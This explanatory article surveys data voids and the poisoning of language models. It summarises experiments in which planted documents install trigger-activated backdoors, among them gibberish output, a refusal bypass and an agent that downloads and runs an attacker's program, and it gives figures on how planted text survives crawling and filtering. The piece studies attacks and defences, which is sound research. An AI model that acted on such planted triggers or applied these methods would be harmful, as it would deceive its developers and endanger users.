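# Data voids and the poisoning of language models: whether planted text works best where little else is written

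## What a data void is and how planted text reaches a model

A data void is a term, question, topic or language for which little or no reliable text exists. A search for such a term returns few pages, so whoever wrote them supplies almost everything the searcher finds. The idea comes from work on search engines, but it now also matters for large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Developers train these models on vast collections of web pages, and many assistants also search the web before they answer. Somebody who wants to change what the models say or do can therefore put text on the web for them to pick up, which is called planted text. Competing text is text on the same subject that contradicts or outweighs the planted text, and a data void has hardly any of it.

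It is plausible that planted text has its greatest effect in a data void, but this idea combines several claims that rest on different kinds of evidence.

### Where the idea comes from

In 2016, Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft's search engine Bing and danah boyd, a Microsoft researcher and the founder of the research institute Data & Society, were following online forums where people discussed how to take over rarely used search terms. As boyd recalled in Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), the people on the forums surrounded a term with many pages so that a curious searcher would wander from one to the next. A company with a new brand name does something similar, but it wants visitors on one website. Golebiewski called the gaps the forum users exploited data voids. Google worked on the same problem under the name "information gap", which according to boyd let it avoid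 using a term coined by a Microsoft employee.

*Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) illustrates the weakness with Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of roughly 500 people. Bing and Google each reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page consisted mostly of entries that weather, directory and land-price services generate automatically for every town in the country. Bing recorded only a very small number of searches for the name in February 2018, probably Golebiewski and boyd's own. Almost anyone could have put their own content on that first page by creating some new pages and doing a little search engine optimization (adjusting pages so that search engines rank them higher). On Bing, fewer than 3% of queries lead to the second page of results.

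Harrold-Oklaunion was harmless because nobody was searching for it. Golebiewski and boyd held that a void is generally not a problem until searches for it rise, and manipulators can cause that rise themselves, for instance by using the term on talk radio or adding it to a Wikipedia entry. In *The spike and the long tail*, EC, Copeland and colleagues (2020) saw more risk in the quiet periods, because a void that only a few people visit can hold false text for years without anyone correcting it.

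### Five types of void

The primer listed three kinds of void. In a fuller report of October 2019, under the same title, Golebiewski and boyd arrived at five.

Breaking news opens a void for a few hours. In November 2017 a gunman attacked a Baptist church in Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town that almost nobody had searched for before. While newsrooms were still confirming details, people on Twitter and Reddit tied the town, and then the gunman's name, to Antifa, a label for militant left-wing anti-fascists. The false link reached the first page of search results and the search box's automatic suggestions. Reporters eventually fill such a void, but not always in time. EC and colleagues found that the *Washington Post* and FactCheck.org corrected the Antifa story hours or even days after the searches had died down, though some smaller outlets were quicker. They also doubted that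 "void" is the right word for those first hours, when true eyewitness accounts circulate alongside the rumours.

Strategic new terms are data voids that manipulators create. "Crisis actor" once meant a person who plays a victim in an emergency drill. After the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook school, conspiracy theorists began using it for real victims, whom they accused of acting, and spent years building up pages and videos around the phrase. When CNN interviewed a survivor of the 2018 Parkland school shooting so that he could deny the accusation, searches for the term rose sharply, and much of what people found was material the conspiracy theorists had already published. The void existed because reputable publishers had seldom written about the phrase's new meaning.

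Outdated terms become data voids because writers stop using a phrase before people stop searching for it. "Social justice" is the usual example. Activists and institutions used the term less, opponents wrote about it more, and search engines rank newer pages higher. In the talk *Agnotology and Epistemological Fragmentation*, boyd (2019) described a student who hears the phrase in class, looks it up on YouTube and gets as the first result a video from a conservative organisation that treats the idea as a fabrication.

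A concept is fragmented when two phrases for it lead to separate bodies of text. During the Catholic Church's abuse scandal in the summer of 2018, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" at first returned different clusters of pages with different political leanings, so the account a searcher found depended on the phrase they used.

Problematic queries, the last type, contain a false or hateful premise, such as "did the Holocaust happen?". Deniers write pages that match the question as worded, and reliable sources often don't. *Google's keyword voids*, a July 2018 blog post, gives a good explanation, using pages that warn parents against a medical injection as its example: it doesn't occur to medical experts that anyone needs them to write the other side.

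Golebiewski and boyd, as quoted in Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019), judged data voids around problematic queries and outdated terms much easier for search companies to repair than those around new terms or breaking news. A search engine can reorder pages but cannot write them, so it has nothing to move up when no good page exists.

Golebiewski and boyd sorted the cases they knew and did not try to count how many voids exist. The warnings that Google places above results it considers low in quality, low in relevance or fast-changing give a partial measure of how common voids are. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* tested 1.4 million different queries in three waves between October 2023 and September 2024, and about 1% of them drew a warning. The queries that drew warnings changed considerably from wave to wave. All the queries came from links that people had shared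 on social media, so the 1% figure does not apply to searches in general, and it covers only the voids that Google's own software recognises.

### The training route and the retrieval route

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment (a "token") in stretches of text. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Names, claims and phrases that recur in the text influence those numbers. Instruction training then uses a much smaller set of example requests with good answers to turn a program that continues text into one that responds to questions.

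Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a free public archive of crawled web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, the training set of the open Olmo 3 models, and 100% of those in DCLM and FineWeb, two other open sets. Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of Dolma 3's documents. Commercial developers may mix their sources differently.

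A page published on the web may never reach a training set. Many sites block crawlers. Extraction software reduces each crawled page to plain text, discarding menus and other boilerplate. Rules and classifiers called corpus filters then decide which pages to keep, but none of these steps checks whether a statement is true. Dolma 3's filters, for example, drop pages of unsuitable length or with too much repetition, keep only those that a language classifier rates as English with a probability above 0.65, and score the remainder for quality.

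Graf and colleagues estimated how much planted text would survive this pipeline if somebody posted it in the public comment sections of websites. Without posting anything online, they replaced real comments in their own copies of crawled pages with planted question-and-answer pairs, about 37 words long on average, and ran the pages through the pipeline. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. Extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that still held them passed every filter. Multiplying these rates (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives about 0.0013, or one success in roughly 750 attempts on pages picked at random. At that rate, getting 250 planted documents into the training set would take close to 190,000 attempts, which they consider feasible with automated posting. Text in online advertisements never reached the filters because it does not appear in the plain text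 that crawlers save.

The effect of planted text that gets into the training data must then survive instruction training. Graf and colleagues pretrained small models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text mixed with planted statements that favoured one company over a rival, in pairs such as Boeing and Airbus. The models' preferences shifted clearly. After instruction training on clean data, the smallest model retained about 40% of the shift, and a model of 709 million parameters retained less than 15%. These results don't show whether the retained share keeps falling in commercial models, which are far larger.

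Boeing and Airbus are also very far from being data voids, so planted text can evidently work outside voids if there is enough of it. Planted text made up between 0.001% and 0.1% of all training text. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest rate meant about half a million planted tokens. It would be useful to know how much less would be enough in a void.

In all of these cases, planted text takes the training route: it enters the training data and changes the model itself. On the retrieval route, the model stays the same. When a user asks a question, the assistant queries a search engine, fetches some of the pages and writes an answer from them, and one of those pages is planted. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) tests all five types of void on three assistants. It points out that assistants are especially likely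 to search when a question concerns a void, because the training data probably had nothing on it.

When a model uses search, a planted page can affect its answers as soon as the search engine has indexed the page, and the effect ends when the page drops out of the results. Text planted to reach a model through training has no effect until a crawler collects it and a developer trains a new model on it. After that, it can affect answers without any search, and removing its influence may require the developer to train the model again from the beginning.

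Guerra and colleagues also argue that retrieval makes an old weakness worse. A person who searches for an obscure term and sees an odd assortment of blogs and fringe forums may grow suspicious, but an assistant turns the same sources into a few fluent paragraphs, which may give the reader less reason to doubt them.

### A void in one place may not be a void in another

Golebiewski and boyd had only search engines to consider. Planted text can reach a language model through training or through search, so it matters where other text is missing. It could be missing from at least three places: the web as a whole, a particular training set or a particular search index.

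A subject can be well covered on the web and nearly absent from a training set. The newspapers that reported on it may block crawlers, and a filter like Dolma 3's discards articles in Hungarian. The training set also lacks anything that happened after the crawl. A day after the Sutherland Springs shooting, a web search would have found plenty of sound reporting, but a model trained on text from the previous month would have had nothing about the shooting.

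Conversely, a data void can exist in search results even when the training data covers the topic well. Decades of serious writing on social justice should still be in an archive of crawled pages, and a model trained on that archive would presumably reflect it. But a search engine that favours recent pages could give an assistant mostly the newer, hostile ones.

Search engines also differ from one another. When Stanford's Internet Observatory compared Bing with Google, the query "vaccines autism" brought up six anti-vaccination sites on Bing and none on Google, as Input's *bing spreads more disinformation than google* reported. According to the Prindle Institute, the Stanford researchers traced part of the overall gap between the two engines to the way each handles data voids. The vaccine query is a poor example of a data void, because so much has been written on the subject that only the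 ranking can explain the result, but it does show that two assistants relying on different search engines may get different pages for the same question. Search results can also lag behind the web, because a new website's pages may not be listed until the search engine's crawler finds them.

### Three claims and a ratio

The thesis is that planted text has the most effect in data voids, and that one campaign could mislead many models at once. It combines three claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

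1. Planted text needs less volume in a void than on a subject with plenty of competing text. This would be wrong if a model needed much the same number of planted documents everywhere, or if a thinly covered subject left too faint a trace to matter.
2. Attackers can find voids that people ask about, or can make voids and get people to ask. Otherwise they gain cheap control over answers that nobody requests.
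3. The same planted text affects several developers' models alike. Different crawls, corpus filters or search indexes could let it into one model and keep it out of the next.

For the claim about volume it helps to have a number. Mannino, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Data void exploits*, proposed measures that follow the progress of both sides in a void, the "disinformer" and the "mitigator" who tries to fill it with better content. A cruder measure is enough to see the principle. If p planted and c competing documents deal with a matter, the evidence share of the planted text is

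s = p/(p + c)

Suppose p is 250. Graf and colleagues report that Souly and colleagues (2025) could use that many documents to install a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when its trigger is present. If no other document mentions the matter, c is 0 and s, the planted share, is 1. With 250 competing documents, s is 0.5. With 250,000, it is 250/250,250, or about 0.001.

Solving for p gives p = cs/(1 − s), the number of planted documents needed to reach a share s against c competing ones. To make up half of the documents, an attacker has to plant one for every competing document. To make up a tenth, the attacker needs one for every nine, which is nearly 28,000 against 250,000 competing documents but only one or two against a dozen.

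The evidence share, s, depends on which set of pages is counted. Suppose the web has 250 planted pages in English and 2,250 accurate pages in another language, so the share is 0.1. An English-only corpus filter removes the accurate pages and raises the share in the training set to 1, without any further action by the attacker. On the retrieval route, only the pages that the assistant fetches count. If three out of five are planted, s is 0.6, regardless of how many accurate pages appear lower in the search results.

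The evidence share, s, simplifies how a model uses evidence because it leaves out the absolute number of pages, which also matters. One planted page on an otherwise empty subject has a share of 1, just as 250 planted pages would, yet a model may learn nothing from a single page in a training set of billions. The ratio also treats all documents equally, although search engines give more weight to established news sites than to unknown ones, and corpus filters may discard one side's pages more readily than the other's.

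Documents also do not always divide neatly into planted and competing text. Hours after the Sutherland Springs shooting, *Newsweek* ran a story on the false Antifa rumour under a headline that attributed it to "far-right media". The story clearly counts as competing text, but search engines cut the attribution from the end of the headline, so searchers saw "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders".

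## Rare trigger strings: the 250-document experiments

The emptiest data void is a string of characters that nobody else has written. If an attacker makes one up and puts it into 250 documents, a model can learn what follows the string only from those documents. Researchers who study backdoors use such strings as triggers, mainly because a trigger that never comes up in ordinary use keeps the planted behaviour hidden. Their experiments also measure how much planted text a model needs when there is practically no competing text, although the researchers weren't studying data voids.

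### A share of the data or a number of documents

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted 0.1% of the text used to pretrain models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters. In one attack, called denial of service, the model learned from the planted documents to answer with gibberish whenever a trigger string appeared. The behaviour persisted after instruction training, and in the strongest case the model produced gibberish on every triggered prompt. The attack still worked when they cut the planted text to 0.001%. Another backdoor, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not measurably survive instruction training.

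All of these models trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% always meant 100 million planted tokens, and the experiment could not show whether the attack depends on the share of planted text or the amount. The difference matters because developers train larger models on more text. If the share matters, the attacker has to write more as training sets grow. At 0.1%, a training set of 260 billion tokens would require 260 million planted tokens. If the attack depends on the amount instead, a larger training set offers no extra protection and gives the attacker more pages to target.

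Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, set out to separate the two. Most of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute or Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each set at random positions. They trained each of the eight combinations of model size and training set with each number of planted documents, using three random seeds each time, for a total of 72 models.

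The planted behaviour was again gibberish. Each planted document began with ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The trigger was the Linux command "sudo" in capitals and angle brackets. That exact string may occasionally appear on ordinary web pages, so the data void was perhaps not completely empty, but hardly anyone else would have followed the string with gibberish.

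### What 100, 250 and 500 documents did

To tell gibberish from normal text, Souly and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Zhang and colleagues treated text with a perplexity above 100 as gibberish, meaning the average token had less than a 1% chance. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then measured the difference in perplexity between the two sets of continuations. Text was already visibly damaged when perplexity rose by more than 50.

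The attack failed at every model size with 100 planted documents and worked at every size with 250. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table compares that amount with each model's training data. The perplexity figures are approximate readings from the charts in Anthropic's account of the study.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Planted share of tokens | Rise in perplexity late in training |
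|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

With 250 planted documents, perplexity rose least in the smallest model, and the rise began only about three quarters of the way through training, even though planted text made up about 22 times as large a share of its training data as of the largest model's. If dilution by clean text decided the outcome, the smallest model should have been the easiest to corrupt. With 500 documents, all four model sizes ended close together, between roughly 355 and 460, so "near-constant" describes that result better than the one for 250.

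The charts also show how many planted documents a model had been trained on when it began producing gibberish. The number was roughly 100 to 125 for the 7-billion and 13-billion models, and 150 to 250 for the smallest model. So 250 is not a precise minimum, and the larger models that got only 100 documents may have fallen just short of what was needed. Souly and colleagues did not test any number between 100 and 250.

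The constant number could also be a coincidence, since larger models learn more from each example, and this might happen to cancel out the extra clean text they train on. The runs on half and double the usual amount of data help test this, because they changed the amount of clean text but not the model's size. At both 600 million and 2 billion parameters, the gibberish began after about the same number of planted documents in all three training sets. But the largest set was only four times the size of the smallest.

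### Switching to German, and fine-tuning

Full pretraining runs are expensive, so Souly and colleagues tested a second behaviour by resuming the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a published copy saved halfway through. Planted passages taught it to switch from English to German after three Latin-sounding words. They varied the planted share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many planted passages the model had seen. They also resumed training from copies saved about a quarter of the way through, halfway and almost at the end. At the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), all three copies learned the switch equally fast, although the last had seen about four times as much clean text as the first.

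The number of planted passages needed was not always in the hundreds. In the test with the three copies, the switch took four added batches made up entirely of planted passages, which at 1,024 per batch is over 4,000. It took more planted passages when they sat close together. Souly and colleagues suspect this is because the training program adjusts the parameters once per batch, so a hundred planted passages in the same batch produce only one adjustment. "Near-constant" therefore means that the number barely changes with the amount of clean text, though it can change a great deal with the behaviour and with how the planted text is spread out.

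They also tested the backdoor's precision by giving the model a string that resembled the trigger and counting how often it stayed in English. It nearly always did in the runs that mixed planted and clean passages. After solid batches of planted text, similar strings could also make it switch languages at first, but a little more clean training confined the switch to the real trigger. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. A developer who tests such a model without knowing the trigger is unlikely to notice anything, and an attacker may even gain from having the text planted early in training, since the later clean text makes the backdoor more precise.

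The widest test of dilution came from fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Here Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and it made very little difference. For n examples in total, of which β were planted, they fitted the success rate with

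success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Solving this for a success rate of 80% gives about 30 planted examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit the data about as well, so the exact numbers mean little, but the raw results also show a weak dependence on n. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, success passed 80% between 50 and 90 planted examples at each of three dataset sizes, the largest a hundred times the smallest. The learning rate mattered much more. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number needed from 90 to 20.

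### Why clean text may not dilute the effect

One explanation fits the idea of a data void very well. The attacker cares only about what the model predicts after the trigger, and only documents that contain the trigger bear directly on that prediction. Adding another 200 billion tokens of text without the trigger does not directly contradict the planted documents, so the evidence share stays at 1 however large the training set grows.

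The experiments are consistent with this interpretation but do not test it. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean text, but not the amount of competing text containing the trigger. One could test the interpretation by keeping the 250 planted documents, adding 250 or 2,500 documents in which the same string precedes normal text, and checking whether the gibberish weakens. If it stayed as strong as before, the lack of competing text would have had little to do with the original result.

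A different kind of damage gives some indirect support. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text with no trigger at all and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. Writing ε for the corrupted share, they found that the relative rise in perplexity roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

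where C and a depend on the model's size and on how long it has trained. So the damage shrinks as the corrupted share shrinks. That is what one would expect if clean text competes with the corrupted text, since both contain the same common words. But each corrupted model had the same token budget as the clean model they compared it with, and at a fixed budget a smaller share is also a smaller number. The contrast with trigger strings is therefore suggestive at most.

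Training on clean text can also weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues stopped adding planted passages and trained Pythia on clean text for at least another 1,700 steps, the switch to German slowly became less reliable, although none of the clean text was about the trigger. The decay went further in fine-tuning, where 100,000 clean examples brought the success rate close to zero if all the planted examples came at the start. The likely reason is that a model stores everything in the same parameters, so learning other things gradually disturbs what it learned about the trigger. The main experiments hardly showed this decay because planted documents kept appearing until the end of training. An attacker would get the same benefit if their pages were spread across a crawl and the developer then shuffled the documents.

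Training on examples that contradicted the behaviour weakened the backdoor much faster than training on unrelated clean text. Souly and colleagues started with versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had learned to switch to German after training on 90 or 180 planted examples, then trained them further on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples pushed the backdoor's success rate below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 brought it almost to zero. The examples targeted the behaviour and not the trigger, so other text may compete with a backdoor even when none of it contains the trigger. A real developer would have to guess which behaviour to train against, which is unusually easy in the German example.

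### Harder behaviours and later training

Producing gibberish is about the simplest thing a backdoor can do, and it is nearly harmless. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining, without any later training. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, which is small for a real training set. The original OLMo models were trained on around 2 trillion tokens, based on the 100 billion that Zhang and colleagues used being about 5% of the total. It is unknown whether 250 documents would still be enough at that scale.

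It is also uncertain whether such backdoors would survive a commercial developer's later training. Souly and colleagues did not apply such training to their main models. Zhang and colleagues found that the gibberish backdoor survived it, and Graf and colleagues found that planted preferences faded more in larger models. Souly and colleagues also cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who found that backdoors lasted better in larger models but had added them after pretraining.

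In the closest follow-up so far, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a much harder behaviour in models that operate a computer through typed commands. When the trigger appeared, the model was supposed to download and run a program from the attacker's server. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on partly planted text, then trained them further in three clean stages. They counted the attack as successful on a test prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced the harmful command.

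With 250 planted documents, they recorded no successes after later training, either with an ordinary trigger at any of the three model sizes or with a rare string at the two smaller ones. They did not try the rare string with so few documents at the largest size. With 2,500 documents and a rare string, the 4-billion model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. At a planted share of 0.1%, or about half a million documents of the length they used, the average was 10.5%, and three runs that differed only in their random seed ranged from 3.8% to 20%. So the figure of 250 does not carry over to this behaviour, at least after later training.

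It is hard to say whether the number of planted documents needed is constant for this behaviour. With 50,000 planted documents and a rare string, the success rates for the three model sizes, from smallest to largest, were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. These were single runs, and results vary too much between seeds for them to show a trend. When the planted share was fixed at 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, larger models were more vulnerable, which is the opposite of what Graf and colleagues found for preferences between well-known companies. The two studies differ in too many other ways to attribute this difference to the data void, even though a rare string has no competing text and a company like Boeing has plenty.

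Hu and colleagues also found that the rare string, ten Japanese-style full stops in a row, worked on 10.5% of prompts, while an ordinary trigger, any file path containing the word "anthropic", worked on 92.7%. This shows that an unused string is not enough to make a planted behaviour strong. But they tested the two triggers on different tasks. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where running a downloaded script is natural. The rare string appeared next to unrelated tasks, and they had deliberately removed requests to download or install anything. A file path containing "anthropic" may also be fairly rare in web text, even though the company's name is common. The comparison therefore doesn't show that competing text is harmless to the attacker.

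The ordinary trigger has a further advantage, because users at the company would supply the file path themselves. Nobody types ten Japanese full stops by accident, so an attacker with a made-up trigger like that also has to put it in front of the model, for instance on a web page that an assistant will fetch. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a publisher might do this so that assistants produce nonsense when they retrieve its copyrighted pages.

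### Filters and other defences

In these experiments the researchers added the planted documents directly to the training data. A developer's corpus filters would probably catch many documents that end in hundreds of random tokens, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that filters based on perplexity may detect this kind of attack. Planted text that reads like normal prose is harder to catch. Hu and colleagues compared documents that imitated a conversation with an assistant against documents that stated what the trigger does, in the style of a manual or a forum answer. The second kind worked far better (92.7% against 3.2% for the ordinary trigger in the largest model), and it contains less that a filter could detect.

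A small fixed number of documents also makes filtering harder. A filter that removes nine tenths of the planted text helps a great deal if an attacker needs 0.1% of the training data, but if 250 documents are enough, it fails once 2,500 get past the other obstacles. Anthropic nevertheless considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to commit to the planted text first and the developer can then inspect the data and the finished model. It adds that the main difficulty for attackers was already getting any particular page into a training set, rather than the number of documents needed.

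Two defences are designed to work without advance knowledge of the attack. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes a way to train an instruction-following model so that backdoors lose their effect, even if the developer knows neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour. *TraceGuard* (2026) filters training data by looking for patterns that planted examples share, and it does not need an estimate of how much of the data is planted. It suppressed a wide range of attacks across 19 test configurations, but these used pairs of images and captions. It also removed some examples from data sets in which nothing was planted.

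## False facts that compete with true ones in the training text

Many pages name Paris as the capital of France, while a made-up trigger string has no competing text. If competing text protects a fact, an attacker should need far more planted text to make a model name Berlin instead than to make it respond to an invented string. Graf and colleagues shifted model preferences between Boeing and Airbus, which suggests that any such protection is incomplete. Other researchers have tested this protection by taking models that already stated a fact correctly and training them further on text that contradicts it.

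### Raising the share of false statements

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) used four of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. They picked 52 facts, mostly general knowledge, and gave each a plausible false answer. For example, the fastest animal became the tiger instead of the cheetah, and gold's atomic number became 78 instead of 79. They wrote both versions in the style of encyclopedias, news stories, forum posts, social media captions and academic prose, then continued each model's pretraining on only these passages. In separate runs, 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the passages were false.

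That percentage is the evidence share within the added text. Each run had 12,000 steps of four passages, or about 920 passages per fact if they were spread evenly. The passage counts in the table are based on that assumption.

| Evidence share of the false version | False passages per fact | True passages per fact | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 90 | about 830 | 5–9% |
| 0.5 | about 460 | about 460 | 27–33% |
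| 0.9 | about 830 | about 90 | over 55% |
| 1 | about 920 | 0 | over 55% |

The highest rate, about 64%, came from the 7-billion-parameter model. Typically 25–35% of answers were ambiguous, matching neither version. Excluding these, and assuming they made up 30% of answers, the false version accounted for roughly 10% of the rest when the share of false passages was 0.1, 43% when it was 0.5, and 80–90% at the two highest shares. The answers therefore roughly followed the mix of passages. The original pretraining data must have contained the true answers far more often than the false ones, yet when the added text was evenly split, this earlier training made true answers only slightly more common than false ones.

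These averages over many facts look smoother than the results for any single fact, where the preference often stayed the same for a long stretch of training and then flipped quickly. When all the passages were false, a visible shift came after about 1,000 steps, a twelfth of the run.

No developer would train a model this way, and the training degraded the models' output. Up to about 300 steps, the models could give a coherent justification for a false answer, such as helium having four protons. After more than 1,000 steps, they still gave the false answer, but their justifications broke down into repetition and fragments. Churina and colleagues also kept the total number of passages fixed, so each false passage they added replaced a true one. These runs therefore can't show whether the share of false passages matters or their number.

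### Did common facts give way more easily?

If competing text protects a fact, the best-known facts should resist most. Churina and colleagues found the opposite. For each question, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the true and the false answer:

ΔLL = log p(true answer) − log p(false answer)

A negative value means the model prefers the false answer. Concrete, common facts ended up with more negative values, while specialised facts and facts tied to a particular time stayed comparatively stable. The same few questions did worst in most of the setups, across different model sizes, shares of false text and learning rates, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one run. Taken at face value, this result counts against the thesis that planted text works best where little else is written.

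One possible explanation is that the models had already learned these facts. A model's preference for the true answer can fall further when it starts out strong, as with "cheetah", than when it starts out weak, as with some specialised answers. That would explain why the preference shifted more for common facts, but not why they ended up further on the false side, which is how Churina and colleagues identified the most susceptible facts.

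A second possibility is that some of the false answers were closer to the truth than others. One of the questions that repeatedly had the worst results asks for the rubber object that hockey players hit back and forth. The right answer is "puck" and the planted one is "ball". Several planted passages are about street hockey, which people do play with a ball, so the models had probably read many true sentences that mention hockey and balls together. Models may also switch more easily to everyday words such as "ball" and "tiger" than to an unusual name or number.

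More importantly, none of the examples comes from a data void. The atomic number of gold is specialised compared with the capital of France, but chemistry textbooks routinely give it. The comparison covers only well-covered and extremely well-covered facts, and it groups them by kind rather than by how many pages mention them. It gives a good reason to doubt that more coverage always means more protection, but it doesn't show what happens to a fact that only a dozen pages mention.

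In *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, Peng, Wu and Chen (2025) made ten pairs of a prominent and an obscure topic from the same field, such as Nvidia and the smaller chip maker Lattice Semiconductor. They changed one detail in otherwise accurate articles, for instance moving Nvidia's founding from 1993 to 1990. They then reworded, shortened and expanded the articles, turned them into questions and answers, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them. With 200 planted examples, the error rate on the altered detail rose by 34.9 percentage points for prominent topics and by 53.6 for obscure ones.

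This supports the thesis, but the difference is surprisingly small. Peng and colleagues estimate that an attacker needs about 40% fewer planted examples to do the same damage on an obscure topic, so a prominent topic takes about 1.7 times as many. If there were a hundred times as many pages about Nvidia as about Lattice, and only the planted share of the pages mattered, an attacker would need a hundred times as many planted documents for Nvidia.

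This is probably because the planted examples came last. The model was no longer training on the competing text, so only what it had already learned from that text could counteract them. In an older experiment, reported in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 examples that linked the phrase "this talentless actor" with a positive judgement were enough to overwrite what the model had learned about the phrase in pretraining. During pretraining, planted and competing documents are usually mixed together, so the competing text may do more to counteract the planted text.

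Peng and colleagues tested dilution by mixing 49 or 99 parts of clean text with each part of planted text. This reduced the damage, but obscure topics remained more vulnerable. The clean text came from a general collection of Wikipedia articles, so it did not necessarily contradict the planted text.

They suggest two reasons for the difference between topics. Frequent mentions may leave several copies of a fact in different parts of the model, so damaging one leaves the others intact. Prominent subjects also have more links to related subjects, which may help the model recover the right answer. The first idea fits their finding that models of 70 or 72 billion parameters were damaged less than models of 7 or 8 billion, and that models which developers had shrunk to save computing were damaged more. To test the second idea, they altered facts about Nvidia and its rival AMD together, which did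 about 26% more damage than attacking a prominent topic alone. Doing the same for obscure topics did no extra damage.

Damage also spreads between related topics. Planted text about Nvidia raised the error rate for Nvidia by about 42 points and for AMD by about 15, though none of the planted text was about AMD. An attack on an obscure topic did more damage to its target than an attack on a well-known one, but much less to related topics. A developer who checks a sample of well-known facts would therefore be less likely to notice an attack on an obscure topic.

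Peng and colleagues counted any wrong answer as an error, so a model that merely became less accurate about Lattice counts the same as one that learned the planted date. They also ranked topics by Google searches and Wikipedia page views, which measure how many people look up a subject, not how much has been written about it. Despite these limitations, I'd give their comparison more weight on this question than the one in *Layer of Truth* because it covers a wider range of subjects.

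### A false capital and the decisions that depend on it

In experiments with the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, Tian and Rizoiu (2026, *Misinformation Without Triggers*) used training text that contained 465 true statements about the capital of each of 43 countries. For 11 of the countries, they kept these statements and added up to 1,000 that named the wrong city, such as Berlin for France. A control model got the same number of extra true statements in the same places.

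Tian and Rizoiu scored each model's preference between the two cities from 0 to 1, with 0.5 favouring neither. In the smallest model, the score for the false city rose from 0.17 with 100 false statements to 0.61 with 1,000. The false statements' share of the evidence in the added text rose from 0.18 (100/565) to 0.68 (1,000/1,465), so here too the preference roughly followed the share. The change was much steeper when they counted only which city scored higher. The false city won 54.5% of comparisons with 500 false statements and all of them with 1,000, when false statements outnumbered true ones by about two to one.

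The doses of false text were very large by the standards of pretraining. At 1,000 statements per country, false statements made up about 35% of the training tokens, and they repeated just five sentence patterns. But the experiment could trace the effects of a false fact beyond the model's answers to direct questions.

Tian and Rizoiu designed a guessing game in which a fixed program has to pick the capital of a given country from eight cards, each showing a city. The program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is one of four named cities, and picks the card that best fits the answers. The questions overlap enough for the program to correct any single wrong answer. If a model had fully replaced Paris with Berlin as the capital of France, the program would pick Berlin's card.

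Across eight models with up to 48 billion parameters, 1,000 false statements per capital produced false direct answers in 95.8–100% of cases. Yet the program chose the false capital only 1.7–14.4 percentage points more often than with the control models. Error correction explains only part of this gap. On single questions that separated the true city from the false one, the smallest model favoured the false side 42.4% of the time, compared with 27–29% for the controls. It had learned to complete a sentence about the capital with the wrong city much more thoroughly than to use that city in its other answers.

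Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, also led the program to the right card less often after training on false statements (61.7% of the time) than after training on true ones (88.1%). Most of the lost games ended on a third city, because a mixture of answers that fit Paris and answers that fit Berlin can match a different city better than either.

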